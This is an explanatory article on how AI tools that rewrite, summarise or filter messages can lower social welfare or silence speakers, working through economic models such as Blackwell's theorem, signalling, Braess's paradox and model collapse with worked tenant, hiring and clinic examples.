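# How AI That Rewrites or Filters Messages Can Lower Social Welfare and Silence Speakers

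## AI that rewrites or filters messages, and how its social effect is judged

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which an AI writes, changes, summarises or filters the messages. Examples include a chatbot that redrafts a letter, an email program that offers to finish a sentence, and an inbox that condenses a long thread to two lines. Most of these tools now run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Economists, computer scientists and communication researchers study whether such tools can make people worse off overall even when each user benefits, and whether they lead some people to say less or nothing at all.

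Suppose a tenant writes to a landlord: "NINE days with no heating and a baby in the flat!! I've emailed three times. If it isn't fixed by Friday I'm going to the council." The tenant asks a chatbot to polish the message. The chatbot returns a courteous note saying that the heating has been out for nine days, there is a baby at home, a repair by Friday would be much appreciated, and otherwise it may be necessary to contact the council. The note keeps nearly all the facts, but it omits the three emails, changes "I'm going to" to "may", and no longer shows the landlord how angry the tenant is.

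Other tools would have handled the message differently. If the tenant had typed only "Nine days with no heating and", an email program might have suggested continuing with "I was wondering if there's any update", which takes one keystroke to accept and turns a complaint into an enquiry. A summariser in the landlord's inbox might have shortened the whole message to "Tenant reports heating fault". A filter might have scored the capitals and the threat as abuse and moved the message to a folder that the landlord never opens. In that case, only the polished version would have reached the landlord, despite what it left out.

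Real models do soften messages in much this way. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to polish online comments. It rewrote "Some drunk moron will start another one soon" as "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". A program they had trained to rate toxicity in human writing from 0 to 1 gave the original 0.93 and the polished version 0.01. All the readers in their tests were programs, so the tests don't show how much of the hostility a person would still have noticed.

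### Who controls the mediator

Chen and Chen use the definition given by Hancock, Naaman and Levy in *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020). It covers communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on behalf of one of them to achieve a goal, such as seeming trustworthy. Talking to a voice assistant does not count, because no other person is involved. Hancock and colleagues also exclude email filters and the ranking of social media feeds, because a concept that included every such algorithm would be too broad to guide research.

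That boundary suits studies of how people present themselves to one another, but it works less well for studying welfare, because a complaint left in an unopened folder can do as much harm as one that has been softened. The wider sense of the term therefore also covers filters and summaries, and the mediator is any AI system between the sender and the readers, no matter who controls it.

The effect of these tools on welfare depends a good deal on who controls them. When the tenant picks the chatbot, that is some evidence that the tenant expects to gain, but no evidence about the landlord. When a platform rewords or removes posts, or an employer makes staff answer customers through its drafting tool, there is no such evidence even about the sender. When the landlord installs a summariser, the landlord saves time, while the tenant may not know the tool exists. The same model could do all of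 these jobs, so testing the model alone leaves out information needed to judge its effect on welfare.

These cases overlap in practice. Gmail's suggested replies appear unasked and the sender can ignore them, but Hancock and colleagues point out that merely seeing three ready-made answers may prime the sender's wording. Early suggestions of this kind in text messaging tended to be overly cheerful, such as "sounds great!" Hancock and colleagues also distinguish tools by how much they change, from a corrected spelling to a whole new message, and by how much they do without supervision. A person who picks one of three replies keeps most of the control, while a person who lets a program conduct an online dating conversation gives most of it up.

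### How many people write with AI

More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which lists writing among its leading uses, alongside practical guidance and information-seeking. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sorted conversations by topic and found that these three uses made up nearly 80% of the total, with writing the most common use at work. By mid-2025, writing accounted for about 40% of work-related messages and about a quarter of all messages, down from about a third a year earlier. In about two-thirds of writing requests, users ask the model to modify their own text, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

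Surveys of American workers give a similar picture. Kemp (2026), in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, reported that 52% of workers polled by Gallup in the second quarter of 2026 used AI in their job, and 51% of those users did so for writing and editing. Roughly one American worker in four therefore writes or edits with AI. Many of them do not do so every day, since only 15% of workers used AI daily for any purpose. Among U.S. adults generally, 51% did not use chatbots at all, according to a February 2026 survey reported in the Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*.

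Another way to measure AI use is to look for traces of it in the texts themselves. Chen and Chen cite estimates that by late 2024 about 18% of consumer complaints to a US financial regulator showed signs of AI assistance, as did 24% of corporate press releases. The figure was about 38% for posts on question-answering and blogging sites, and under 3% for Reddit. Surveys and text detection both often miss AI used on the reader's side. If a landlord's inbox condenses a tenant's email, the tenant does not turn up in a survey of AI users, and the email contains no AI-written text for a detector to find.

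### Adding up the gains and losses

In economics, social welfare is the sum of gains and losses to everyone affected: senders, readers and third parties. AI lowers social welfare if this sum is smaller than it would be in the same situation without the AI mediator, which is the no-AI benchmark. This standard is less demanding than perfect communication, since people misread messages without AI too. It also differs from a comparison with the period before AI, because other conditions change over time. For example, a rise in complaints to landlords from one year to the next may be due more to a cold winter than to any software.

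Total welfare can fall even when most users of an AI writing tool gain. In an invented example, ten tenants share a landlord; eight have dripping taps and two have no heating. A long, precise letter takes an evening to write by hand, so without AI only the two cold households write one, and the landlord visits them first. With a chatbot, all ten send long, precise letters, and the landlord visits in no particular order. Each tenant with a dripping tap gains £5 from a quicker repair. Each cold household saves an evening, worth £10, but loses £50 by waiting longer for heat. The net effect is 8 × £5 + 2 × (£10 − £50) = −£40.

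The longer wait is an external effect, a loss that one person's choice causes to others and that the person does not take into account. Tenants with dripping taps benefit from using the chatbot, and the cold households cannot shorten their wait by going back to handwriting, because the other eight letters would still look like theirs. The building is therefore a counterexample to welfare monotonicity, the property that welfare never falls when AI mediation arrives, improves or spreads.

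Tenants can also harm themselves by choosing to polish a complaint, if it gets a slower answer than the angry version would have and they never find out. That loss is real but not external. Better information about what polishing does could help these tenants, but it would do nothing for the cold households, who suffer from what their neighbours send.

Any such loss has to be weighed against the benefits, some of which are large. The most obvious is saved time. Kemp reports that 68% of workers who use AI for writing and editing told Gallup it had improved their productivity. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, cites a national tracker's estimate that generative AI of every kind saved time equal to 2.2% of all US work hours in May 2026. That is a little under an hour in a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users. These are people's own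 estimates of what they save, and they leave out any extra time that readers spend.

AI may do more than save time for people who write in a second language. Without a translator or a drafting tool, a tenant with little English might never send a letter about a cold flat. In that case, the no-AI benchmark is that no letter is sent and the flat stays cold. Hancock and colleagues note that people widely accept AI that makes a message clearer, as in machine translation, but are less sure about AI that makes the sender look good.

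AI can also reduce abuse, though the same edit can do both good and harm. Polishing the "drunk moron" comment spares its readers the insult, but it also hides a hostile writer from a moderator looking for one.

### What the sum leaves out

The result in the tenants' building example depends on how much the wait costs each cold household. If it costs £25 instead of £50, the total becomes a gain of £10, and AI has raised social welfare, even though the two cold households are still £15 worse off each. The usual sum counts a pound the same whoever loses it, so the benefit of quicker tap repairs outweighs their loss. Someone who gives extra weight to those who are worst off would disagree, and would need to state that weighting explicitly.

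The gains are unevenly spread in real life as well. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. Just 9% of workers said AI saved them eight or more hours a week, but they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved, so the average saving is a poor guide to what most workers save. Savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority. The survey covers every use of AI at work, not only messages, and it does not measure who loses.

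Any value in speaking for oneself is harder to count. An apology may matter partly because the person who owes it found the words, so a better-worded one from a machine may be worth less. Hancock and colleagues expect this objection to be weak in business, where people assume that the other side is being strategic, and strong between romantic partners. Seberger, Datta Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Communicative surrogates and the ethics of LLM-mediated communication*, also found unease among academic workers they interviewed during the early spread of ChatGPT. The workers were less troubled by whether its output was correct than by how hard it was to work out what kind of participant in the conversation it had become.

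An economist could try to include the value of keeping one's own voice in the measure of social welfare by asking what people would pay for it. That works if the value is a preference like any other. It works less well if people have a claim to be heard in their own words, because a claim does not weaken when its holder is poor or when others would profit from overriding it. Interviews can establish that people feel uneasy, but not which of these accounts of the unease is right.

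### Distortion, omission and silence

A message can fail at different points, and the evidence for each kind of failure differs. One kind is distortion, in which the message arrives with its meaning, strength or tone changed. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a student essay on self-driving cars. The student wrote that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons". A version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku, given the draft and an expert's comments but asked only to correct the grammar, wrote instead that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It also removed the student's "perhaps". Some distortion is a garbling, a change that depends only on the message and so can remove information about its sender but never add any.

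Omission occurs when a filter or summary does not pass on something a person sent. The landlord's one-line digest leaves out the baby. A digest that covers forty tenants and reports only the common complaints may leave out a tenant altogether. To detect omission, a researcher needs both what people sent and what the reader saw.

A silencing effect occurs when people stop speaking, or say less, because of the mediator or how readers respond to it. What they leave unsaid can't be inspected, so only a comparison with the no-AI benchmark can reveal the effect. Silence can also reinforce itself, as in the spiral of silence, where people who feel outnumbered go quiet and make their view look even rarer.

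Some claims that speakers are "silenced" rest on weaker evidence. In Chen and Chen's tests, Llama-3.1-8B declined to rewrite 7.5% of the messages in the toxicity set, nearly all of them at the hostile end, and Chen and Chen describe the most extreme senders as silenced instead of softened. A refusal silences senders only if they give up. A tenant whose chatbot refuses to polish a furious complaint, for example, can still send the original. The experiment had no human senders, so it cannot show how often people give up.

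One kind of failure does not reliably lead to another. Omission can lead to silence if a tenant learns that angry emails go unread and stops writing, but a tenant who never learns of the filter may keep writing for months. Distortion can even prevent silence, since someone who is afraid of sounding rude or making mistakes in English may complain only because a machine will smooth the wording first.

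## Conditions under which more AI mediation must raise welfare, and how they fail

Welfare monotonicity combines three claims, that welfare does not fall when AI mediation is introduced, when it improves, or when it spreads. The first can hold when either of the others fails. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model an AI whose personalised recommendations lead people to put less effort into learning, which shrinks the community's general knowledge. A moderately accurate AI raises welfare in their model, but the lost knowledge outweighs the better recommendations once accuracy passes a threshold. That threshold depends partly on how sharply people cut back their effort. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) criticises popular accounts for misreading this result as a claim that more precise AI is always worse.

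Other papers use "monotonicity" differently. In welfare theory, it is a requirement on how welfare is measured. *Fair Influence Maximization* (2020) states it as the rule that measured welfare must rise whenever somebody gains and nobody loses. A plain sum of gains and losses satisfies that rule, but it still fell in the tenants' building because the cold households lost. *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) is closer to the sense used here. It examines whether better prediction models lead to better outcomes when software bids in auctions, and it gives a counterexample in which better models lower welfare by 0.09%.

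### A case in which nobody can lose

Introducing an AI writing tool cannot lower welfare if four conditions hold. First, people are free to use the tool or not. Second, anyone who uses it knows what it will send and how that will turn out for them. Third, one person's message does not affect anyone else's welfare. Fourth, readers respond to a message written without AI exactly as they did before the tool existed.

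The proof takes a few lines. Without AI, person i sends some message, or none, and ends up with a payoff uᵢ. When the tool arrives, that choice is still open, and it is still worth uᵢ because readers respond to it as before. The tool adds another option, worth vᵢ after subtracting its price, the effort of using it and any discomfort at sending words that are not one's own. Person i picks the better of the two and gets max(uᵢ, vᵢ), which is never less than uᵢ. Nobody's payoff depends on what others send, so the payoffs simply add up:

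W(with AI) = Σ max(uᵢ, vᵢ) ≥ Σ uᵢ = W(without AI)

For example, a handwritten complaint might be worth £30 to each of two tenants, while one polished by a chatbot is worth £36 to the first and £22 to the second. The first tenant uses the chatbot, the second does not, and the total rises from £60 to £66.

The same reasoning applies as more people adopt the tool, since each new user joins only if they benefit. It also applies to improvements in the tool if users can keep the old version. If the vendor withdraws that version and the new one softens complaints more heavily, a tenant who preferred the old one can be worse off after the update, though no worse off than with no AI at all.

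The condition that messages affect nobody else almost never holds literally, because people write to affect a reader. But total welfare still cannot fall if other people, including readers, do not lose on balance from the switch to AI, though some individuals may end up worse off.

### Which condition each harm breaks

When AI leaves out part or all of a message, the sender usually has no free choice, because someone else controls the filter or summariser. If the landlord knows what the summariser leaves out, the benchmark argument still applies to the landlord, but not to the tenant.

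Distortion does harm when users do not know what they are sending. A student who freely chooses a grammar checker may not know that it has reversed the essay's argument. Rereading the text would fix this problem, but it would not help a tenant who approves every word of a message and misjudges how the landlord will respond.

Homogenisation affects the welfare of people other than the writer. A writer may be happy with a suggested phrase while readers lose a little variety. Edits that are biased in the same direction for everyone can also add up, and *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) shows in a model that a social network can amplify such biases.

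The remaining condition is that readers treat unaided messages as they did before, so that people can still fall back on writing for themselves. It fails when a careful letter no longer shows that its writer made an effort, a loss that Chen and Chen mention for written applications. It also fails when readers become suspicious of everyone or start to expect machine polish, and some people may then stop writing. In the tenants' building, both this condition and the one about other people's welfare failed.

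If one of these conditions fails, more AI mediation is no longer guaranteed to raise welfare, but it doesn't necessarily lower it. For example, a compulsory drafting tool may suit everyone who has to use it, and mediation may affect readers in a way that benefits them, such as by giving them a clearer letter.

### Blackwell's theorem

The benchmark argument is mainly about senders. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a result that applies to readers. It concerns garbling, a change to a message that depends only on the message itself.

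Suppose a landlord who receives a heating complaint has to decide whether to send an emergency engineer tonight or schedule a routine visit. Half the complaints are about a dead boiler and half are about a minor fault. Tenants write angrily 80% of the time when the boiler is dead and 20% of the time when the fault is minor. The right decision is worth £100 to the landlord and the wrong one is worth nothing. A landlord who sends the emergency engineer only to angry tenants is right 80% of the time and can expect £80 per complaint.

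Now suppose a chatbot calms a random half of the angry messages. Angry messages then come from 40% of tenants with dead boilers and 10% of those with minor faults, so the landlord should still send the engineer to the tenants who sent them and let the others wait. But the landlord is now right about 40% of the dead boilers and 90% of the minor faults, so the expected value falls to £65. If the chatbot calms every message, the landlord can only guess, and the value drops to £50.

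Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, give the general form. Let σ(d|s) be the probability of message d when the true state is s. A garbled version has probabilities

σ′(d′|s) = Σ κ(d, d′) σ(d|s), summed over d,

where κ(d, d′) is the chance that the garbling turns message d into d′. The state s does not appear in κ, so the garbling has no access to the facts except through the message. Blackwell's theorem says that σ′ is a garbling of σ if and only if every decision-maker who reasons correctly about probabilities does at least as well with σ as with σ′, whatever the decision.

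A landlord who receives the original messages can achieve anything that is possible with polished ones, and perhaps something better, because the landlord could toss a coin for each angry message and pretend that half of them were calm.

Garbling need not lower welfare either. If leaving a dead boiler overnight costs £1,000 and a needless call-out costs £100, the landlord should send the engineer after every message. Even when the original message is calm, there is a 20% chance that the boiler is dead, so the expected loss is £200 from waiting and £80 from sending the engineer. Polishing then removes only information that the landlord would not have used.

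The theorem is a weaker case against AI tools than it may seem. A chatbot that asks the tenant how long the heating has been off and includes the answer is not garbling the message, because it adds new facts. The theorem also ignores the time and effort of reading. A one-line digest of a long email is a garbling, but a busy landlord may sensibly prefer it. Finally, the theorem assumes that the reader draws the right conclusions. A landlord who throws away every rude letter may make better decisions when a machine has removed the rudeness.

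### When better information hurts a group

The landlord decides alone and can always ignore a message. A member of a group can also ignore information, but cannot stop the others from acting on it. If the others' reactions do harm, everyone may prefer that nobody had learned the information.

Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, study players who report private information to a neutral go-between, which then advises each of them in private. The go-between is not an AI and does not rewrite messages. In their main model, communication never makes any player worse off, for a reason close to the benchmark argument. A player could always send a random report and respond as well as possible to the advice, which would leave that player at least as well off as having no communication. In equilibrium, telling the truth is at least as good for the player as doing this.

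The result depends on how other people's actions affect each player. In an appendix, Dai and Merotto change this one feature and get an example in which everybody loses. One can picture the two players as committee members, each deciding how hard to push towards one side or the other. Player i has a private leaning θᵢ, equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, chooses an action aᵢ, and receives

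uᵢ = θᵢaᵢ + ½aᵢaⱼ − ½aᵢ² − aⱼ²

The terms θᵢaᵢ and −½aᵢ² reward a player for following their own leaning, but not too far. The term ½aᵢaⱼ rewards pushing the same way as the colleague. The last term, −aⱼ², is the negative quadratic externality. A colleague's push in either direction does harm that grows with the square of the push.

Without communication, each player follows their own leaning, so aᵢ = θᵢ. The go-between in effect tells each player whether the other leans positive or negative. This helps them coordinate, which gains each player between 5/72 and 17/72, depending on their leaning. But it also makes their actions more extreme, which raises the average harm from the colleague's push from 24/72 to 46/72, a loss of 22/72. The net effect on player i is |θᵢ|/6 − 17/72, which is negative for every possible leaning. Even players at the extremes, who gain most from coordination, end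 up 5/72 worse off.

Neither player can avoid this harm by lying, because a false report changes the direction of the colleague's push but not the average harm it does. A player who ignores the advice only loses the benefit of coordination. Both players would be better off with a go-between that sent no messages, even though it would be a complete garbling of this one. Under Blackwell's theorem, garbling can't make a single decision-maker better off.

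Information can also benefit a group at the expense of outsiders. One of Dai and Merotto's motivating cases is RealPage, whose software combined private data from competing landlords to recommend rents. In their model, firms compete on price and have private knowledge of demand. Informative communication raises both profits and total surplus, so total surplus satisfies welfare monotonicity, but consumers lose because prices follow demand more closely.

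### When advice replaces checking

Even a lone reader may make a worse decision after receiving more information, if it changes how much the reader then investigates. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a person who gets advice from an AI, chooses how much to investigate at a cost, and then acts. The paper distinguishes gross utility, the quality of the final decision, from net utility, which subtracts the cost of investigating.

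In one example, a clinician must decide whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 3 if the illness is severe, 1 if the patient is low-risk and −3 if the patient has a condition that makes treatment dangerous. The probabilities are 10%, 30% and 60%. Without AI, the clinician runs tests and reaches a gross utility of 0.364. Testing costs 0.244, which leaves a net utility of 0.120. With an AI that identifies every severe case but does not distinguish the other two kinds of patient, the clinician treats only the severe cases and stops testing. Gross utility falls by 17.6%, to 0.300, because the clinician no longer looks for the low-risk patients whom treatment would have helped. Net utility rises to 0.300 because there is no longer any testing cost.

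Chen and colleagues prove that whenever some harmful signal exists, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers gross utility and then raises it. In the clinic example, gross utility would fall from 0.364 with no advice to 0.300 when the AI reveals only the severe cases, then rise to 0.600 when it reveals everything. This requires at least three states. With only two, such as a dead boiler and a minor fault, advice never lowers the quality of decisions in their model.

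Whether such a drop lowers social welfare depends on how large a stake other people have in the decision. In the clinic example, the clinician gains 0.180 while the quality of the decision falls by 0.064. Social welfare therefore falls if other people's stake in that quality is more than about 2.8 times the clinician's own. A landlord's email digest that flags only emergencies could have a similar effect if the landlord stops reading the other emails and the tenants bear most of the consequences.

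This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which takes the decision problem as fixed. Here the cost of learning more depends on what the person already believes, so advice changes the decision problem. Under the cost formula in the clinic example, advice never lowers net utility, but Chen and colleagues give another formula under which it lowers both gross and net utility.

### Losses that build up over time

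The benchmark argument compares two options at one moment, but using AI may change the value of the unaided option over months or years. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models this for workers' skills. Better AI helps workers at every skill level, but it can also leave more of them at the low level. In a made-up example, 80% of workers are skilled and earn 10, while the rest earn 4, so the average is 8.8. Better AI raises these earnings to 11 and 5, but only 40% of workers now stay skilled, so the average falls to 7.4.

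In two further models, a shared alternative to AI, or the AI itself, can get worse as more people rely on the AI. In one, an AI answers questions that people would otherwise ask on a forum, and in the other it does a person's share of joint work. Neither model covers the rewriting of messages, but both are relevant here because everyone can end up worse off even though people choose freely.

Taitler and Ben-Porat (2024), in *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, start from the competition between ChatGPT and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Braess's paradox is that adding a road can make journeys longer, because drivers who each pick their fastest route crowd the same stretches. In each round of the model, people choose between the AI and the forum based on how useful each was in the previous round. The AI's answers become more outdated until the company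 pays to retrain it. The forum becomes less useful as people leave, since fewer remain to answer. Taitler and Ben-Porat call a training schedule socially harmful if users' total utility is lower than it would have been with the forum alone.

In one numerical example, a freshly trained AI is worth 3 to a user and loses half its value in each round without retraining. The forum is worth 1 when everyone uses it and nothing when it is empty. If the company trains only once, users' total welfare is higher than with the forum alone for the first six rounds and lower from then on. A company that maximises revenue would instead train in 7 of the 20 rounds, and users would end up better off than with the forum alone.

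The paradox appears if users instead all start on the AI and always pick whichever option was better in the previous round, however small the difference. The forum is empty and worth 0, so even a very stale AI beats it. The company keeps all its users without retraining the AI, so it has no reason to pay for retraining. Over 20 rounds each user gets about 6, compared with 20 from a busy forum. Everyone would gain if all users moved to the forum together, but a user who moved alone would find it empty.

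In their model, Taitler and Ben-Porat's remedy is to limit the time between training rounds, and they derive conditions a regulator could check without the company's usage data. They treat the forum as passive, although they acknowledge that Stack Overflow made a deal with OpenAI while they were writing. A chatbot that can search the web would also become outdated more slowly than the one in their model.

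### Model collapse

In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026), the decay happens in the AI itself. Model collapse occurs when a model loses quality and variety because it learns from the output of earlier models. In the paper's game, people work in pairs, and each can do their share by hand, leave it to AI or do nothing. Working by hand has a cost c_h and produces a benefit b, half of which goes to the partner. Using AI has a lower cost, c_a, and produces b − mx, where x is the share of people using AI and m is the strength of the collapse. Over time, people copy whoever is doing better.

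Without AI, people do the work only if their half of the benefit exceeds the cost (b > 2c_h). Baumann and colleagues call tasks that meet this condition high-incentive. In one set of values they use, c_h is 2, c_a is 1.5, b is 4.5 or 3.5, and m is 0.4 or 2. These values give the following average payoffs.

| Task, with an example | Welfare without AI | Welfare with AI | Where people settle |
|---|---|---|---|
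| Low incentive, weak collapse (transcription) | 0 | 1.6 | All use AI |
| Low incentive, strong collapse (public code documentation) | 0 | 0.375 | A quarter use AI, the rest do nothing |
| High incentive, weak collapse (help with diagnosis) | 2.5 | 2.6 | All use AI |
| High incentive, strong collapse (poetry, journalism) | 2.5 | 2.25 | Half use AI, half work by hand |

AI helps with the low-incentive tasks because nobody would do them without it. With high-incentive tasks and weak collapse, AI raises welfare only if the effort it saves exceeds the loss from the collapse. The saving here is 0.5, so a collapse of 0.4 leaves a small gain, while one of 0.8 causes a loss.

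For high-incentive tasks with strong collapse, Baumann and colleagues prove that welfare always falls. People who still work by hand put in the same effort and produce the same benefit as before, but they are worse off because they get less from partners who use AI. In a stable mixture, both groups must be equally well off, or people would switch, so AI users are worse off by the same amount.

Some AI use still raises welfare in the poetry case. Welfare peaks at about 2.53 when one person in eight uses AI, and it drops below the no-AI level once more than a quarter do. Half of people end up using it because each user saves effort but bears only part of the damage. Habits can make the loss worse. In an extension of the model where people who use AI for busy-work must also use it for poetry, spending more time on busy-work can increase the overall loss, even though AI is good for busy-work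 alone.

The weak point is m, because Baumann and colleagues assume its values instead of estimating them and concede that the decline is hard to quantify. Language models have kept improving while AI-written text has spread through their training data, so either the collapse has been weak so far or other advances have outpaced it. The theorem about inevitable losses applies only where the collapse is strong.

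## Models in which readers learn less from polished messages

The landlord of the tenants' building could no longer learn from long letters which flats were cold once a chatbot could write them. The handwritten letter had been a signal, meaning a message or act from which readers can learn something about the sender because it is harder for some senders than for others.

The economist Michael Spence set out the theory of signals in 1973. Suppose an interview is worth 12 hours of work to any job applicant, and a polished page takes a strong applicant 2 hours and a weak one 4. If the employer interviews only people who send three polished pages, a strong applicant spends 6 hours to gain 12. A weak applicant would spend 12 hours to gain 12, and so has no reason to try. The employer can therefore tell the two apart, even if the pages have no use in themselves.

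Style can work in the same way. Someone who has worked in a trade uses its vocabulary correctly without thinking, while an outsider might need days to learn to imitate it. The tenants' anger may also be a signal, if tenants reporting minor faults would be embarrassed to sound furious.

AI weakens a signal by reducing the effort it takes from people who used to find it hard to send. If a chatbot cuts the time per page to 1 hour for strong applicants and 1.5 hours for weak ones, a weak applicant can write three pages in only 4.5 hours. Everyone then sends three pages, so the employer can no longer use them to distinguish strong applicants from weak ones.

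### When AI makes messages easier to read

Polishing a message may also help readers by making it clearer. *How will Generative AI impact Communication?* (Gans, 2024) presents one model in which AI makes messages easier to absorb and another in which it only hides how much effort went into them.

In the salience model, a message is either important to the reader or worthless, and only the sender knows which. Reading takes effort, and the reader must decide whether to read before finding out. The sender can put effort into making the message clearer, which reduces the reader's effort. Senders of important messages care more about being read.

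In an invented example, half of all messages are important and worth 10 to the reader, and the rest are worth nothing. Reading a message takes effort equal to 6, or 4 if the message is clear. Being read is worth 8 to the sender of an important message and 3 to the sender of a worthless one. A reader who can't tell which messages are important expects to gain 5 from a message that takes 6 in effort to read, and so reads nothing. AI reduces the effort of making a message clear, with the following average gains per message.

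| Cost of making a message clear | Who pays it | Reader's gain | Senders' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Senders of important messages | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 2.5 | Everyone | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | Everyone | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Both senders and the reader benefit when the cost of clarity falls from 10 to 5. Only senders of important messages make them clear, so the reader can read the clear messages and skip the rest. At 2.5, senders of worthless messages make theirs clear too. The reader still finds it worthwhile to read everything, but now wastes effort on the worthless half. Total welfare falls slightly, then recovers as AI lowers the cost further, because senders save more than the reader lost. Gans shows that lowering the cost of clarity in this model always benefits senders and always increases communication, but can hurt readers.

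The reader's gain would drop to zero if reading a clear message reduced their payoff by 5.5 instead of 4. Reading everything would no longer be worthwhile. Just enough senders of worthless messages would still polish them to make the reader indifferent between reading a clear message and ignoring it.

Even an AI that makes messages more relevant can leave the reader worse off. Suppose making a message clear lowers the sender's payoff by 5, and better targeting raises the share of important messages from 50% to 65%. The reader is now willing to read any message, so senders stop making their messages clear, and the reader's gain falls from 3 to 0.5.

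These results assume that the people with the most useful messages also most want to be read. With scam emails, the senders who most want to be read may have the least useful messages. Clear writing would then, if anything, suggest a less useful message, and Gans notes that the reader would have to accept all messages or reject them all.

### When AI hides effort

In Gans's signalling model, effort shows only that the sender thought the message was worth the trouble; it does not make the message easier to read. The more effort a sender makes, the more likely the reader is to notice it. AI can make any message look as if it took effort, so readers notice real effort less often.

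In Gans's example, the reader notices effort e with probability μ√e, where μ is 1 before AI and lower afterwards. Let v be what being read is worth to the sender of a worthless message. Senders of important messages put in just enough effort to make copying them pointless, which happens when

μ√e × v = e, so √e = μv

The chance that the reader notices the effort and reads the message is then μ²v. If v is 0.8 and μ is 1 before AI, the reader reads 80% of important messages. If AI halves μ, that drops to 20%.

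Senders also make less effort, 0.16 instead of 0.64, but this does not make up for the messages that go unread. The senders' and the reader's net gains both fall to a quarter of what they were. As μ approaches zero, communication stops. AI does no harm in this model if the reader would have read every message anyway.

The pessimistic result follows partly from the assumption that the AI only hides effort, since such an AI could hardly help. Translating a tenant's complaint is closer to the salience model, because the landlord gets a readable letter, while writing someone's condolence letter is closer to the signalling model. Both effects are present when AI helps with a job application, and which is larger depends on whom the AI helps most.

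### Whom the tool helps most

Suppose an employer has 100 applicants, half of them strong. Without AI, 90% of the strong applicants and 30% of the weak ones write a good letter. That makes 45 good letters from strong applicants and 15 from weak ones, so 75% of the applicants with good letters are strong. A strong hire is worth 10 and a weak one costs 15, so an applicant is worth hiring only if the chance that they are strong is above 60%. The employer hires everyone with a good letter, for a surplus of 45 × 10 − 15 × 15 = 225.

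With AI, 95% of strong applicants and 85% of weak ones write good letters. An applicant with a good letter now has only about a 53% chance of being strong, so the employer hires nobody and the surplus falls from 225 to zero. AI improves both groups' letters, but 45 strong applicants lose jobs they would have got without it.

The loss in welfare may be smaller than 225, because people also save the effort of writing. If each of the 60 good letters used to take effort worth more than 3.75, and AI letters take none, the saving outweighs the lost surplus. The loss is also smaller if a weak hire costs less. At a cost of 5 instead of 15, the employer would go on hiring everyone with a good letter, and the surplus would fall from 375 to 262.5.

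Now suppose that AI raises the rate to 95% for strong applicants but lowers it to 15% for weak ones, perhaps because weak applicants can't spot its mistakes. An applicant with a good letter then has an 86% chance of being strong, and the surplus rises to 362.5. The result reverses because of AI's effect on weak applicants, since strong applicants get the same help in both cases.

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, turn this reversal into a general theory. In their model, the quality of a pitch is

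s = a + eₙ + G·e_g + ε

Here a is effort, eₙ is the sender's expertise and ε is luck. G is 1 if AI is available and 0 if not, and e_g is how much AI improves that sender's pitch. The reader sees only s, knows whether AI is available, and rewards the sender according to the expertise they infer from s. All senders end up making the same effort, so effort doesn't affect who looks better.

Whether AI makes readers more accurate depends on the covariance between expertise and the boost from AI, which is positive if experts gain more than novices and negative if they gain less. Cowgill and colleagues prove that accuracy improves only if this covariance is extreme in either direction. They consider an extremely negative value unlikely, since it would mean that readers could recognize experts by their worse pitches.

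In the paper's example, expertise and luck each have a variance of 1, and the boost has a variance of 2. The reader's average squared error is 0.5 without AI. With AI, it falls to 0.33 if the covariance between expertise and the boost is 1, but rises to 0.75 if the covariance is 0. If the covariance is −1, the error is 1, the same as if the reader had not read the pitch. AI improves accuracy only if the covariance is above about 0.62.

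AI can therefore do harm even when it doesn't favour novices. A boost that varies between writers but is unrelated to their expertise acts like extra luck. A boost that was the same for everyone would do no harm, because readers would mark every pitch down by that amount. The gains in accuracy are consistent with Blackwell's theorem, since a boost that depends on expertise is not a garbling.

### An experiment with pitches

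Cowgill and colleagues tested the theory in 2023 with people recruited online. The 343 senders wrote either job applications or start-up pitches. Each wrote for one field they had worked in and one they had not, first unaided and then with the option of using ChatGPT to improve the text. Another 801 people, who had experience of hiring or investing, judged the texts, usually eight each, and estimated the chance that the writer had worked in the field. They knew which texts had ChatGPT's help.

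ChatGPT raised the average rating slightly, from 2.83 to 2.91 out of 5, and brought the ratings closer together. Evaluators put the chance of expertise at 45% on average with or without ChatGPT, when the true share was about half. But with ChatGPT they found it harder to tell which writers were experts, and Cowgill and colleagues report that screening errors rose by 4–9%.

That range combines different measures. The 4% is the rise in the uncertainty of the evaluators' estimates. The 9% is the rise in squared errors measured proportionally, a method that gives a lot of weight to small errors. The plain average of the squared errors rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could be due to chance.

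The counts behind these figures show why. With ChatGPT, evaluators were confident and right in 19% of cases instead of 22%, but they were also confident and wrong in 16% instead of 17%, so they lost confidence more than accuracy. They also had little accuracy to lose, since answering 50% every time would have given an average squared error of only 0.25.

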